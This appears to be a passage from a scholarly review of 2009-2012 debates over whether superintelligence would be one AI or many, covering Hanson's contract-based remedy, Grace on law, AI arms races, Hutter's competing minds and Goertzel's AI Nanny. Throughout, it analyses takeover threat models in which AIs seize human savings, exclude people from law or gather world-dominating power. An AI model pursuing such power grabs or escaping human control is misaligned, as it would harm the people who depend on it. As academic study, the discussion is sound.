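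A rival would limit the genie's power, but the genie would still take its goal literally. If one genie wanted to maximise pleasure and an equally strong one wanted to minimise human suffering, the balance of power between them would not protect people. The two goals have long been opposed in moral philosophy, but the genies would have little to fight about. The first would want the matter in human bodies, and the second would want there to be no humans. Once the humans were gone, the second would let the first build its tiny minds, because those minds are not human.

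Other pairs of genies would have conflicting goals. If one wanted to rewire everybody and the other wanted to leave human brains as they are, both might fail. People might then be better off than with the first genie alone, or they might be caught in a war between the two. So a second AI with different goals can make things better or worse, which supports Muehlhauser and Helm's remark that such a world would be harder to predict.

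The survey papers' main conclusion, that human values are complex and hard to specify, doesn't depend on the number of AIs. Part of the evidence comes from a psychology experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few of the men noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they had preferred that face. If people know their own wishes this poorly, a programmer will have trouble writing them into a machine, whether there is one machine or many.

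Muehlhauser and Helm's proposed remedy depends on how many superintelligences there are. They recommended further work on theories that define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, for example if they knew more. Yudkowsky had already suggested building such a theory into the world's first "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself into a superintelligence. It would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. If this AI became dominant, it would bring about the future people would want under those conditions, but if it were one of several superintelligences, it would have to negotiate with the others on humanity's behalf.

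### Why the singular was convenient

These papers discussed a single AI partly for simplicity and lack of space, but also because of their subject. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an AI with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of the world. Researchers can at least hope to write down a utility function, inspect it and prove things about it. A population of AIs might not have a utility function as a group, even if each member has its own.

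Suppose that three AIs vote on whether to use a continent for forests, farms or factories. They rank the options as follows:

- The first AI prefers forests to farms, and farms to factories.
- The second prefers farms to factories, and factories to forests.
- The third prefers factories to forests, and forests to farms.

Two of the three AIs prefer forests to farms, two prefer farms to factories, and two prefer factories to forests. The group's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described for human voters in the eighteenth century. The group therefore has no goal system of its own, even though nothing is wrong with any of the three individual goal systems. What happens to the continent would depend on the order of the votes or on who could make a credible threat.

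Much of the theory about one agent also applies to many. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones. Both claims can be true of a single agent or of each agent in a group.

Not knowing how to give an AI good goals is also a problem when there are a thousand AIs. Authors who wanted to show that the problem was hard could therefore discuss only one AI without weakening their argument. Assuming a single AI is riskier when proposing solutions, because a method that makes one AI safe does not make the world safe if other people have built AIs without it.

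Assuming a single superintelligence also leaves its designers to deal with political conflicts. Muehlhauser and Helm noted that satisfying one person's preferences can conflict with satisfying another's, and they listed "Whose values should be extrapolated?" among the open questions. The designers would have to settle such conflicts in the AI's goal system before switching it on, or give it a procedure for settling them. With several AIs, different groups might each have one that works for them, and the groups' disagreements would continue as bargaining or war between machines.

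Eden and colleagues sent fifteen questions to the contributors to their volume, which includes the two 2012 chapters. The questions covered subjects ranging from Moore's law to the effects of a singularity on religion, but none was about how many superintelligences there would be. One was about whether it makes sense to speak of multiple singularities, but it concerned past events and separate fields such as chess and face recognition.

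## 2012: Hanson's replies and the answers to them

Hanson thought that Chalmers and the Singularity Institute's writers had mistaken a very old problem for a new one, and in 2012 he published a short reply to each. He answered Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, and Muehlhauser and Salamon in a comment that followed their chapter. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later posted that comment online, with his own response, as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*.

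In both replies, Hanson treats AIs as humanity's descendants, and the dangers they pose as those a stronger younger generation always poses to an older one. He does not argue in either reply that there will be many AIs. But the remedy he offered Chalmers, firm enforcement of contracts, restrains AIs only if they need contracts to deal with one another. He had been working toward this remedy since 2009.

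### Law before values

In the week after the Singularity Summit of October 2009, where Chalmers had spoken, Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, with no values of their own. At a workshop after the summit, two dozen experts would accept far more impressive machines, but mostly agreed that the machines must have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups in *Prefer law to values* (2009).

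Hanson thought people should judge robots the way they would judge a new country if they had to leave their own. They would want a country that pays for their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps robbers in check. They would hardly look for one with sickly and dim inhabitants, or choose by the values those inhabitants report to pollsters. Similarly, he argued, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones to have around are productive and law-abiding. He thought it hardly matters what robots want if they get it by trading.

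Hanson thought that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell. They will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, who mainly need the locals to respect their property. Their "retirement income" could then buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich and strange world, provided that the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves.

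This condition makes the number of robots important. A foreign retiree's savings are fairly safe because the courts that protect her bank account also protect the accounts of the locals, who would not want those courts to fail. If one inhabitant owned the whole country, he would have no such reason to keep the courts running.

Chalmers answered the 2009 post in a footnote to his 2010 article. He thought that an AI much more powerful than people, and with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. The comparison leaves out a difference that Hanson relied on. Unlike ants, people would start out as owners in a legal system that AIs had joined, and AIs would have to take that status away from them.

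In April 2010 Hanson responded to Chalmers's article with *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He complained that every reason Chalmers had given to fear robots would also be a reason to fear foreigners, and he went through the reasons people have for such fear.

One reason is an inherited fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts and treaties now work between people who share very little, as long as each side knows what behaviour to expect and can translate what the other says. Another reason is that rich newcomers may outbid you for things in short supply, such as houses with a view of the sea. Shared values make this problem worse, because a newcomer who prefers mountains leaves the coast to you. The last reason is war and theft. Hanson took this danger seriously, but he thought that people had reduced it by getting better at making commitments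 and monitoring important acts, not by becoming more alike.

The point about sea views works well for tastes but less well for energy and raw materials, which are useful for almost any goal. An AI that doesn't care about the view may still want raw materials from the seabed.

Hanson recommended saving to anyone who feared that richer beings would crowd out their descendants completely. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century, so modest savings could support many descendants if property rights hold. Hanson mentioned in passing that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to live on, and they had no savings.

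Some readers took Hanson to mean that robots' values make no difference, so on 6 April he added a clarification with two priorities. First, people should live intermingled with robots, so that many natural alliances include both and the line between "them" and "us" is less noticeable. Second, robots and people should use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two. These measures are the main protection in Hanson's scheme against AIs that keep the law among themselves but drop it for everyone else.

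### A conflict between generations

Hanson's 2012 reply to Chalmers began with economic growth. He repeated his 2008 calculation that the economy might come to double every few months, and added an estimate of when this new era would begin. The industrial economy has already doubled more times than the foraging or farming economies did. If eras contain roughly similar numbers of doublings, and if there is to be a new era, it should begin within a century or so. Hanson argued that superintelligence would then arrive through a simple continuation of history, and that Chalmers's special argument about machines that design better machines adds little.

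Chalmers had compared a superintelligent system with a person, and a person with a mouse. Hanson replied that curing diseases and ending poverty depend on the total capacity of a civilisation, and much less on the capacity of an isolated individual. Measured by that total capacity, he thought, people are already as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago at many mental tasks as those ancestors were beyond a mouse.

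Hanson's measure presupposes a population because it applies to a whole civilisation. It can rise a thousandfold without any single mind becoming much cleverer, though Hanson also expected, with less confidence, that individual creatures and devices would improve. The measure is a sensible way to track progress, but it leaves out the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which one system holds most of the new capacity and may not share it.

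Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored time. One of Hanson's examples of rising intelligence was the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores in rich countries by about three points a decade. At that rate, scores would rise 90 points, or six standard deviations, in 300 years, and the average person would score as high as about one person in a billion does today. Chalmers thought this might reach AI+ at best, and would fall far short of the gap between people and mice. Economic and cultural development might do more. But by Hanson's own account, the last increase of that size took 100,000 years, and Chalmers could find no argument that the next would take only a few centuries.

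Chalmers is right about the Flynn effect but a little unfair on growth, because Hanson argued for a speed-up on the grounds that growth had sped up before. Hanson's argument has a different problem. In his 2008 article, he thought the most likely cause of the next speed-up was machines that do mental work as well as people. If the growth trend continues only because somebody builds such machines, it is not a route to superintelligence that avoids AI, and the questions of who builds and controls them remain.

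The rest of Hanson's reply is about conflict. Generations alive at the same time compete for resources, and the old are in a weak position because their abilities fade while those of the young grow. Hanson wrote that, in the extreme, the young might exterminate the old. Market economies mostly avoid this by letting people save in their strongest years for their weakest. In rich countries, strangers usually honor these savings, although crime, taxes and inflation reduce them.

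Older generations also want younger ones to keep their loyalties to a religion, a nation, or a moral code. Bequests can help with this. For example, a woman might leave money to an AI on condition that it keep speaking Welsh with anyone who asks. The AI need not care about Welsh, as long as it wants the money more than it minds the trouble. Hanson pointed out that compound interest gives the old enormous sums to pay for this. He admitted that present law enforces few such conditions, because people dislike being ruled by "dead hands".

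He recommended strong enforcement of both kinds of contract as the most promising remedy. If courts enforced them simply and consistently for long enough, the practice would be deeply entrenched by the time people were weak. Their descendants would hesitate to break it, "for fear that violations would lead to further unraveling of contract practice". Larger social orders rest on contracts, so an AI that helped cancel human pensions might put its own agreements at risk.

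The speed of change gives this argument some support that Hanson did not mention. Young people have a selfish reason to honour pensions, because they expect to grow old. AIs will not become human, but they may well become obsolete. If a new generation of AIs appears every few months, each generation has reason to want a world in which the strong pay what they owe to the weak. This applies only to AIs that expect successors with separate interests, which excludes a single system that keeps improving itself and is never replaced.

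Hanson compared his remedy, contracts, with an ideal that Chalmers had described, in which people can prove that AIs will always have benign values and will pass them on to every system they create. He thought contracts were far easier and safer, and had often succeeded in history. He acknowledged Chalmers's footnote and agreed that contracts might not work in every scenario. But Chalmers had called it optimistic to expect the first AI++ to come from anything so heavily constrained. Hanson was therefore comparing contracts with a standard that Chalmers hardly expected anybody to meet. A fairer comparison would have been with a rougher effort to give AIs decent values.

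Hanson also listed ways in which conflict with AIs might differ from older conflicts. Faster growth could mean that more generations are alive at once and differ more in ability. Copying minds, or writing their values down explicitly, might make it easier to pass on values. That last possibility favours Chalmers's approach, since parents have never been able to read or edit what their children value.

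Hanson announced the reply on his blog, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, and quoted his two priorities from 2010 beside its conclusion. In the journal article, he calls for "broad-based" enforcement but leaves out his advice about living intermingled, which was the main safeguard for it.

### What people could offer

Chalmers saw two obvious problems, both due to the enormous difference in power between AI+ systems and people. People may not be able to offer AIs enough to keep their promises when the AIs would gain more by breaking them. AIs may also have little incentive to respect the human legal system at all.

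Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that people could negotiate with such machines, for a similar reason: the machines could produce whatever people offered more effectively than people could.

Economists have a standard answer to this about work. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 1,000 invoices, while a person can write one report or check 50 invoices. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to check 50 invoices, it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. Both therefore gain if the person checks the 50 invoices in exchange for more than one report but fewer than five. But this depends on the AI's time being scarce, and Hanson himself had predicted that cheap copying would push wages below what people could live on.

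Hanson's remedy therefore relies on people's savings rather than their labour. Savings are claims on things that already exist, so the argument about bargaining is less relevant here. A retired teacher can collect her pension without outproducing her pension fund's manager, but the manager must have some reason not to keep the money. If she has only her savings to offer, an AI strong enough to take them does not need to earn them, and only a wider legal order can restrain it.

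Chalmers concluded that everything depended on the AIs' values and motives. If these were enough like those of humans, people might have something to offer and AIs might care about legal stability. He thought even this was far from clear, given the history of indigenous and invading societies. If the AIs' motives were different, human behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do. In both cases, he thought, somebody would have to make sure that the AIs' values fell within an appropriate range before Hanson's contracts could work.

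Hanson's argument needs much less than shared values, as long as AIs want things that others control. An AI that wants only paperclips still needs steel, and if other AIs own the steel and can defend it, it has to buy. It then has a use for contracts even if it has no sympathy for people. Chalmers's worry is strongest for an AI that can simply take the steel. His example of invading societies also shows that similar motives are not enough to protect property. Invaders and indigenous peoples were all human, with much the same basic motives, but that often did little to protect indigenous property.

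### "Value totalitarians"

Hanson began his comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon with three long-term trends: humanity's total power has increased; the increase has become faster, mostly in a few large jumps; and human values have changed, fastest when power grew fastest. Lifespans have not become shorter, so people now see more change in a lifetime than before. Older people live to see younger ones with stranger values and more power over them. Hanson gave no measure of how fast values change, and his third trend is harder to check than the other two.

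Hanson quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning with "descendant" in place of "AI" to show how little of it depended on AI. He wrote that descendants could have more capacity and different values whether they were machines or "biological meat", and that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

Muehlhauser and Salamon preferred AIs with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, and they wanted to delay progress in capability until somebody had worked out how to build such AIs. Hanson compared this position to that of political totalitarians, who give up economic growth to keep control of institutions. He used "value totalitarian" for someone who gives up growth in capacity to keep control of everything that affects values.

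Hanson then wrote that the plan would require transparent AI to be one of the early and efficient kinds, or less careful designs would overtake it. It would also require either that all teams agree on good values or that the first to succeed stop the rest. He doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power needed even to attempt it, but he still thought value totalitarianism was one of the responses people should consider.

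This is one of the clearest statements in the period's literature of what safety by design demands from the rest of the world, but it is a little too strict. Hanson's two options, that every team agrees or that one team stops the rest, are the only ones if a single unfriendly AI can destroy everybody, or if the aim is, as he described it, that no AI anywhere should ever have unwanted values. In two of Yudkowsky's four cases from 2008, however, people survive some hostile AIs because Friendly ones protect them. If the aim is that people survive, and defence is strong, it might be enough for most teams to agree.

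Bensinger expected Muehlhauser and Salamon to reject Hanson's description of them, and he also replied to the comparison of AIs with children. He argued that calling a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus your "child" gives you no reason to treat it as you would your daughter. Anyone who makes the comparison has to argue that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. And if people can choose how closely the AIs they build resemble descendants, someone has to explain why they should choose a closer resemblance.

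Bensinger also denied that giving an AI good values is brainwashing. Suppose one approach produces an AI that is friendly to humans and another produces an unfriendly one. You can accuse the builders of the friendly AI of cruelly preventing the unfriendly one from existing, but the same accusation applies to builders who make the opposite choice. The unfriendly approach is probably much easier, but he did not think that being easier, or being chosen blindly, made it morally better.

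This is a convincing reply to the charge of brainwashing, because an AI has no earlier values for its builders to override. But it does not address Hanson's worry about power. A team that stops all other teams has enormous power over people, which is a concern even if the AI it builds has little in common with a child.

The comparison with human generations is hardest to defend when it comes to extinction, which Muehlhauser and Salamon feared an AI might cause incidentally. A reader of Bensinger's post argued that generations have disagreed about relatively small things, such as which god to worship or which enemies to kill, compared with whether to convert the Earth and its occupants into computing material. The reader also observed that the young have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate the old, and suspected that value totalitarianism would be more popular if they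 had.

Hanson had mentioned extermination as the extreme case of generational conflict. But the remedies he cited as successful, pensions and bequests, come from families and nations in which hardly anybody wanted extermination. They are weak evidence about AIs that might want it or not mind it. His comparison is more persuasive for emulations, which would begin with human values. Another commenter made this point and added that Hanson had misread Muehlhauser and Salamon as distrusting emulated people, when the "brain-inspired" AI they distrusted meant programs loosely modelled on the brain.

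### Who needs the law?

Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, at first thought law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as humans. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she explained why she had partly changed her mind.

Grace noticed that the pessimistic argument is about one powerful AI dealing with one person. If the AI could use the person's property better, by enough to cover the cost of stealing it, the AI is better off with the person dead. People then assume that the same holds for many AIs and many people. But in a large group with no law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and a stronger one may always form. Law can prevent this because nearly everyone commits in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so a strong robber faces a stronger opponent.

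Grace gave two reasons why such a commitment might last among agents with no human feelings. First, anybody who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority, and every approach to a possible ally risks exposure and punishment. Second, a successful robbery sets a precedent. The robbers now belong to a smaller group that has shown it will plunder its weaker members, and many of them could be next. She was less sure how much of today's peace comes from compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack.

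The fear of being next drives Hanson's unravelling. Guive Assadi relies on the same mechanism in *The case for AI property rights*, one of several later proposals, including Salib and Goldstein (2026), to give AIs legal rights for the sake of human safety. To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that AIs could gain 5 percent of the world's wealth by seizing all human savings. Suppose also that the seizure would have a 60 percent chance of making contracts unravel, which would cost the AIs 10 percent of the world's wealth. Their expected loss is 0.6 × 10, or 6 percent. This exceeds the gain, so AIs that care only about wealth would leave the savings alone.

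A sole ruler with no trading partners has no contracts to lose, so nothing offsets its gain. Grace put the same point in terms of power: an agent stronger than the rest of the world combined already has its majority. This much favours Hanson, who expected a competitive economy. But many AIs can be in the same position as the sole ruler if they can exclude people and keep contracts among themselves:

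| Who could seize the savings | Gain | Chance that contracts unravel | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many AIs that share one law with people | 5% | 60% | 6% | −1% |
| Many AIs that can exclude people | 5% | 0% | 0% | +5% |
| A sole ruler | 5% | 0% | 0% | +5% |

The argument depends on whether AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent. Grace thought an obvious line between humans and AIs would make it look like a special case. If everybody expects the plunder to stop at that line, AIs on the safe side have little to fear, and each also expects the others to join in. She therefore wanted a great variety of robots and of robot-human mixtures to blur the line, and she thought it would be terrible to begin with separate laws for each group. Hanson had given much the same advice in his addition of 6 April.

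History gives some reason to take exclusion seriously. In an 1868 treaty the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota and other Sioux, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the land back. American contract law kept working. Settlers kept suing one another over debts, and British investors kept buying American railway bonds. Both groups evidently believed that they would not be treated as the Sioux had been. Governments today can likewise freeze the assets of particular foreigners without ruining the credit of their own banks.

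Living intermingled with AIs would help protect people's property, but perhaps less than Hanson and Grace hoped. If people and AIs own the same companies through the same funds, it is hard to rob only the people. But ownership is recorded, and machines are very good at sorting records. AIs that wanted to cancel only the shares held by humans would need a list of those shares, and tax authorities already have most of that information.

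Even under a shared law, fear that contracts will unravel is not enough to restrain each AI. Suppose a hundred equal AIs stand to divide the 5 percent, and one steals its share, 0.05 percent of world wealth. If contracts unravel, the thief bears a hundredth of the 10 percent loss, or 0.1 percent. It can expect to gain unless the theft raises the chance of unravelling by more than 50 percentage points, which a single small theft is unlikely to do. Enforcement is therefore essential, and the other AIs need enough power to catch and punish the thief.

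If the enforcement covers the whole world and no AI can resist it, it comes close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Hanson objected to value totalitarians partly because they would need a global power to police values. His own remedy may eventually need a global power too, though one with a much smaller job. Checking whether an AI has paid a pension is easier than checking what it values, and leaves it free in everything else.

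Hanson's argument would grow stronger over time, because AIs would probably become much richer than people, making human savings a smaller and smaller prize. If those savings shrank to 0.1 percent of world wealth, even a 1 percent chance of unravelling would be enough to offset the gain from robbing people. This assumes that robbing them would carry some risk of unravelling.

But people need things besides their savings. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone then alive who needed it, but newcomers would have to buy their own. Ten billion humans would lose that vote by ten thousand to one, without the AIs breaking any contract. The AIs could also pay every pension in full after hyperinflation had made the money worthless. Enforcing contracts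 would therefore not be enough, because people also need some protection from those who make the rules. Hanson had seen part of this problem in 2009, when he allowed that large numbers of immigrants might vote to overturn the law that the natives depended on.

A reader of *Prefer law to values* objected that a fair market would not survive under a singleton, though it might if many AIs competed with one another. The law would therefore have to include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Contract law alone does not do this, because an AI could keep every promise it made and grow legally until it was stronger than everyone else combined, then stop paying.

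## 2009 to 2012: races between builders, a society of AIs, or one guardian

Hanson's contracts protect people only while nobody is stronger than everyone else combined. A government might try to reach that position by building the first superintelligent AI. Shulman began studying races to build such an AI in 2009. In 2012 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter described a society of competing AIs, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that people build one AI to stop all the others.

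### Why a state might race

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) starts from a dispute about regulation. Some authors wanted governments to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asked where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, and returned to the question with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong in a 2011 extended abstract.

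Shulman and Armstrong thought an intelligence explosion would matter to the balance between leading powers because it would speed up the development of new technology. If it made research a hundred times faster and the rival were six months behind, the leader would have made fifty years of progress at the old rate before the rival's own explosion began. They thought a lead of many technological generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They did not expect AI weapons themselves to upset the balance. A state with slightly worse drones than its rival can still deter an attack with its old nuclear missiles.

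A lead of months or years has some precedent. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. If AI projects finished that far apart and the speed-up was large, the leader could secure a monopoly on military power. Shulman and Armstrong thought it could do so far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

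So their race begins with several competitors and may end with one, but only if the explosion is local and very fast. The leader also has to turn designs into working equipment and find the other side's submarines. A nuclear power that sees the gap opening has good reason to threaten or strike while it still can. (Whether advanced AI would overturn the nuclear balance is still an open question in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).)

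The prospect of a decisive lead also helps explain why a state might accept a risk of catastrophe. An AI disaster would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner. To see how this affects the choice, suppose that two equally capable states are racing. Each values winning at 100 and catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If either hurries, the risk is 30 percent, and a state that hurries against a careful rival wins nine times out of ten if there is no catastrophe. The average result for one state then depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be:

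| What the two states do | If coming second is worth 20 | If coming second is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 57 | 86 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 64 | 69 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | 20 | 57 |
| Both hurry | 42 | 63 |

If a state dreads coming second, it does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. When both states feel this way, both hurry, and each gets a payoff of 42 when it could have had 57. Being careful is better for a state that could accept second place, provided it expects its rival to be careful too. Shulman and Armstrong planned a formal model of such a race. They later wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Bostrom, in which more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger. MIRI announced the paper in *New Paper*.

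My numbers would be misleading if they suggested that hurrying is always rational.

These payoffs make human extinction only a little worse than defeat. A state that assigned catastrophe a payoff of minus 1,000 would stay careful as long as its rival did, even if it dreaded coming second. The race is therefore most dangerous when leaders underestimate the risk. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers that were most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

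They found little in nuclear history to show how leaders would weigh such a risk, because no government had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious chance of human extinction. Scientists on the Manhattan Project did consider whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations made this look extremely improbable. A more formal analysis came only after the tests.

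With more computing power, a project can run its AIs faster or make more copies of them. Either would speed up the work but could reduce supervision, because people could no longer follow in detail what the AIs were doing.

### Treaties and their enforcement

Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to countries that can deter it, while a single project capable of an intelligence explosion endangers all of them. But an AI treaty would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research, as they saw it, needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch both throughout every member state. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion could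 become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI might solve this problem. If it gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could end the race by enforcing safety rules on everyone, and then take the later steps slowly. Their monopoly could also become permanent, and Shulman and Armstrong named lasting totalitarianism as one possible result. The proposal depends on the winner of a reckless race becoming cautious afterward. The winner might do so, since it would no longer have a rival to fear, but a power that had never worried much about the risk would be more likely to win.

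### Hutter's society of virtual minds

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) was another reply to Chalmers. Awret's *Introduction* to the same journal issue (2012) described the default state of Hutter's singularity as superintelligent systems interacting in a virtual world. Hanson thought Hutter's paper was the best reply apart from his own, and quoted it at length in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

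Hutter expected people to try out many goals in AIs and in their own uploaded selves. Eventually people would lose control, and the AIs would build further AIs. He thought the result would probably be a society of agents that both cooperate and compete. Computing resources would be limited, and agents that wanted more would tend to get more. Those agents would spread while others perished, until most minds in the society had the goal of competing for resources.

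This can happen quickly even if the ambitious minds are rare at first. Suppose that 10,000 minds in a population of a million want more hardware and increase by 10 percent a month, while the number of other minds stays constant. The two groups will be equal in size after about four years, without any mind attacking another.

Hutter thought these minds would limit their hostility only when doing so was in their interest, but it often might be, just as economic competition has replaced most war among humans. He expected their world to be neither heaven nor hell. They would like fighting over resources, and the winners would enjoy it and the losers would hate it.

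Hutter's argument is useful because it predicts something about AIs' goals without requiring anyone to know what goals they will start with. But, like any argument from selection, it applies only to a population whose members differ and can displace one another. Saved states like those of Shulman's superorganisms could keep one lineage's goals fixed, but they would not stop a greedier lineage from outgrowing it.

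### Cheap copies and cheap lives

Like Hanson, Hutter expected virtual minds to be easy to copy, unless somebody installed global copy protection. He thought easy copying would make life much more diverse and less valuable. Computer game players take risks with their characters' lives because they can start again, and a mind with a backup might treat its own life the same way. Hutter thought it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or even kill AIs at will if they were abundant or had backups. Laws against experimenting on them might therefore never emerge.

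Of the two reasons, abundance and backups, only backups do much to justify the killing. A mind restored from yesterday's copy loses a day, but one without a backup recovers nothing because a billion other minds exist. Abundance lowers the price an employer would pay to replace a mind, which is different from what the mind's life is worth to it.

Hutter also considered what would happen to people who stay outside the virtual world. In an "inward" explosion, the AIs use a fixed amount of matter to build better and better computers. They soon think too fast for outsiders to deal with them, but they don't need to take anything more. In an "outward" explosion, the AIs turn more and more matter into computers, and outsiders can only flee until they run out of places to go.

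Hanson doubted that outsiders would lose their land so quickly. Farmers soon displaced foragers from land they could farm, but industry needed less land, and farming continued through many doublings of the industrial economy. A reader of his post added that solar panels can stand on land too poor for wheat. The precedent is a little weak, because factory workers needed food from farms and AIs would not.

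Hutter thought economic competition might give way to worldwide collaboration, as long as somebody could quickly and effectively eliminate violators. He thought this might require a single powerful world government, the loss of individual privacy and severe limits on freedom, as in an ant hill or a beehive. Easy copying helps explain the need for surveillance, because a violator could hide a backup before being deleted, and the government might have to search every computer to find it.

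### AIs that correct one another

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) hoped that a society of AIs could do much of its own policing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can think about many kinds of problem, as people can.) They drew on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about populations of roughly equal agents. If all the AIs have similar ethics and one starts to go wrong, the others can correct it.

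This would work better if the AIs could inspect one another's thoughts. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project whose design included a planned way to translate one system's thoughts into another's mental language. Each system would learn concepts from its own experience, so even two copies of the same program might need a translator.

AIs with the same design and training can understand one another more easily, but they are also more likely to share a flaw. If they all misunderstand human welfare in the same way, none will see anything to correct. If the AIs came from unrelated projects, their mistakes would be more independent, but they might also have fewer shared standards to enforce.

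Goertzel and Pitt admitted that their proposed society of AIs would offer no protection if one member's intelligence rose sharply while its ethics changed, because the others would be too weak to stop it. They thought a largely uniform community might still keep control of enough resources to fight back, somewhat like an immune system, if it noticed the danger in time. They therefore also recommended keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people and other AIs closely involved.

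### The AI Nanny

Goertzel also proposed a single guardian, first in a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and then in a reply to Chalmers, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). Chalmers had thought that if superintelligence never arrived, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation. Goertzel's reply described one way this might happen. People could build a mildly superhuman AI to prevent superintelligence permanently, or to delay it until they understood how to make it go well.

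The magazine article gave the fuller design. The Nanny would be roughly as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, command a huge number of robots, and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. Its programmers would give it:

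- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
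- a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that human regulators are falling behind. He imagined a few hundred brilliant and disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He disliked permanent limits on technology, and he thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. The Nanny's 200-year term was arbitrary, and people could launch it again if they were still not ready.

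The Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense while it lasted, since it would prevent threats to its own supremacy. One objection, based on Omohundro's work, was that almost any advanced AI would seek power and resources. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments were mainly about AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors. This reply is not very convincing, because an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, with or without competitors. The Nanny's programmers would also have told it to stay in control for up to two centuries.

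Some of the design conditions may conflict. Suppose a laboratory is close to curing dementia with an AI that the Nanny classifies as dangerous, and most people want the work to go on. The Nanny is required to prevent threats, so it should close the laboratory, but it is also inhibited from taking unpopular actions. Its programmers would have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. If they put popular opinion first, the Nanny may fail at its main task. Otherwise, people have much less control over the Nanny than the list suggests.

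### Obsolete on arrival

Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but raised a problem that Goertzel had not discussed. He argued that a Nanny is certainly much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time somebody finishes a Nanny at one level, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI at the next level up.

If ordinary AI advances one level a year, and turning an AI into a Nanny takes an extra eighteen months, a team that starts even with its rivals will finish its Nanny six months after the rivals have moved up a level. Goertzel had compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but this Nanny would have to supervise an AI more intelligent than itself. It might still succeed if it already controlled the robots and the surveillance systems, but its builders would need to get governments to hand these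 over before the rival AI could act.

Chalmers suggested that a worldwide project far larger than any other might avoid the problem. He doubted that countries could coordinate that well, and warned that one breakaway project before the Nanny was complete could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build it. He did not explain why, but one reason might be that the builders would have spent years connecting the world's cameras and robots to a single control system, which the breakaway AI could seize.

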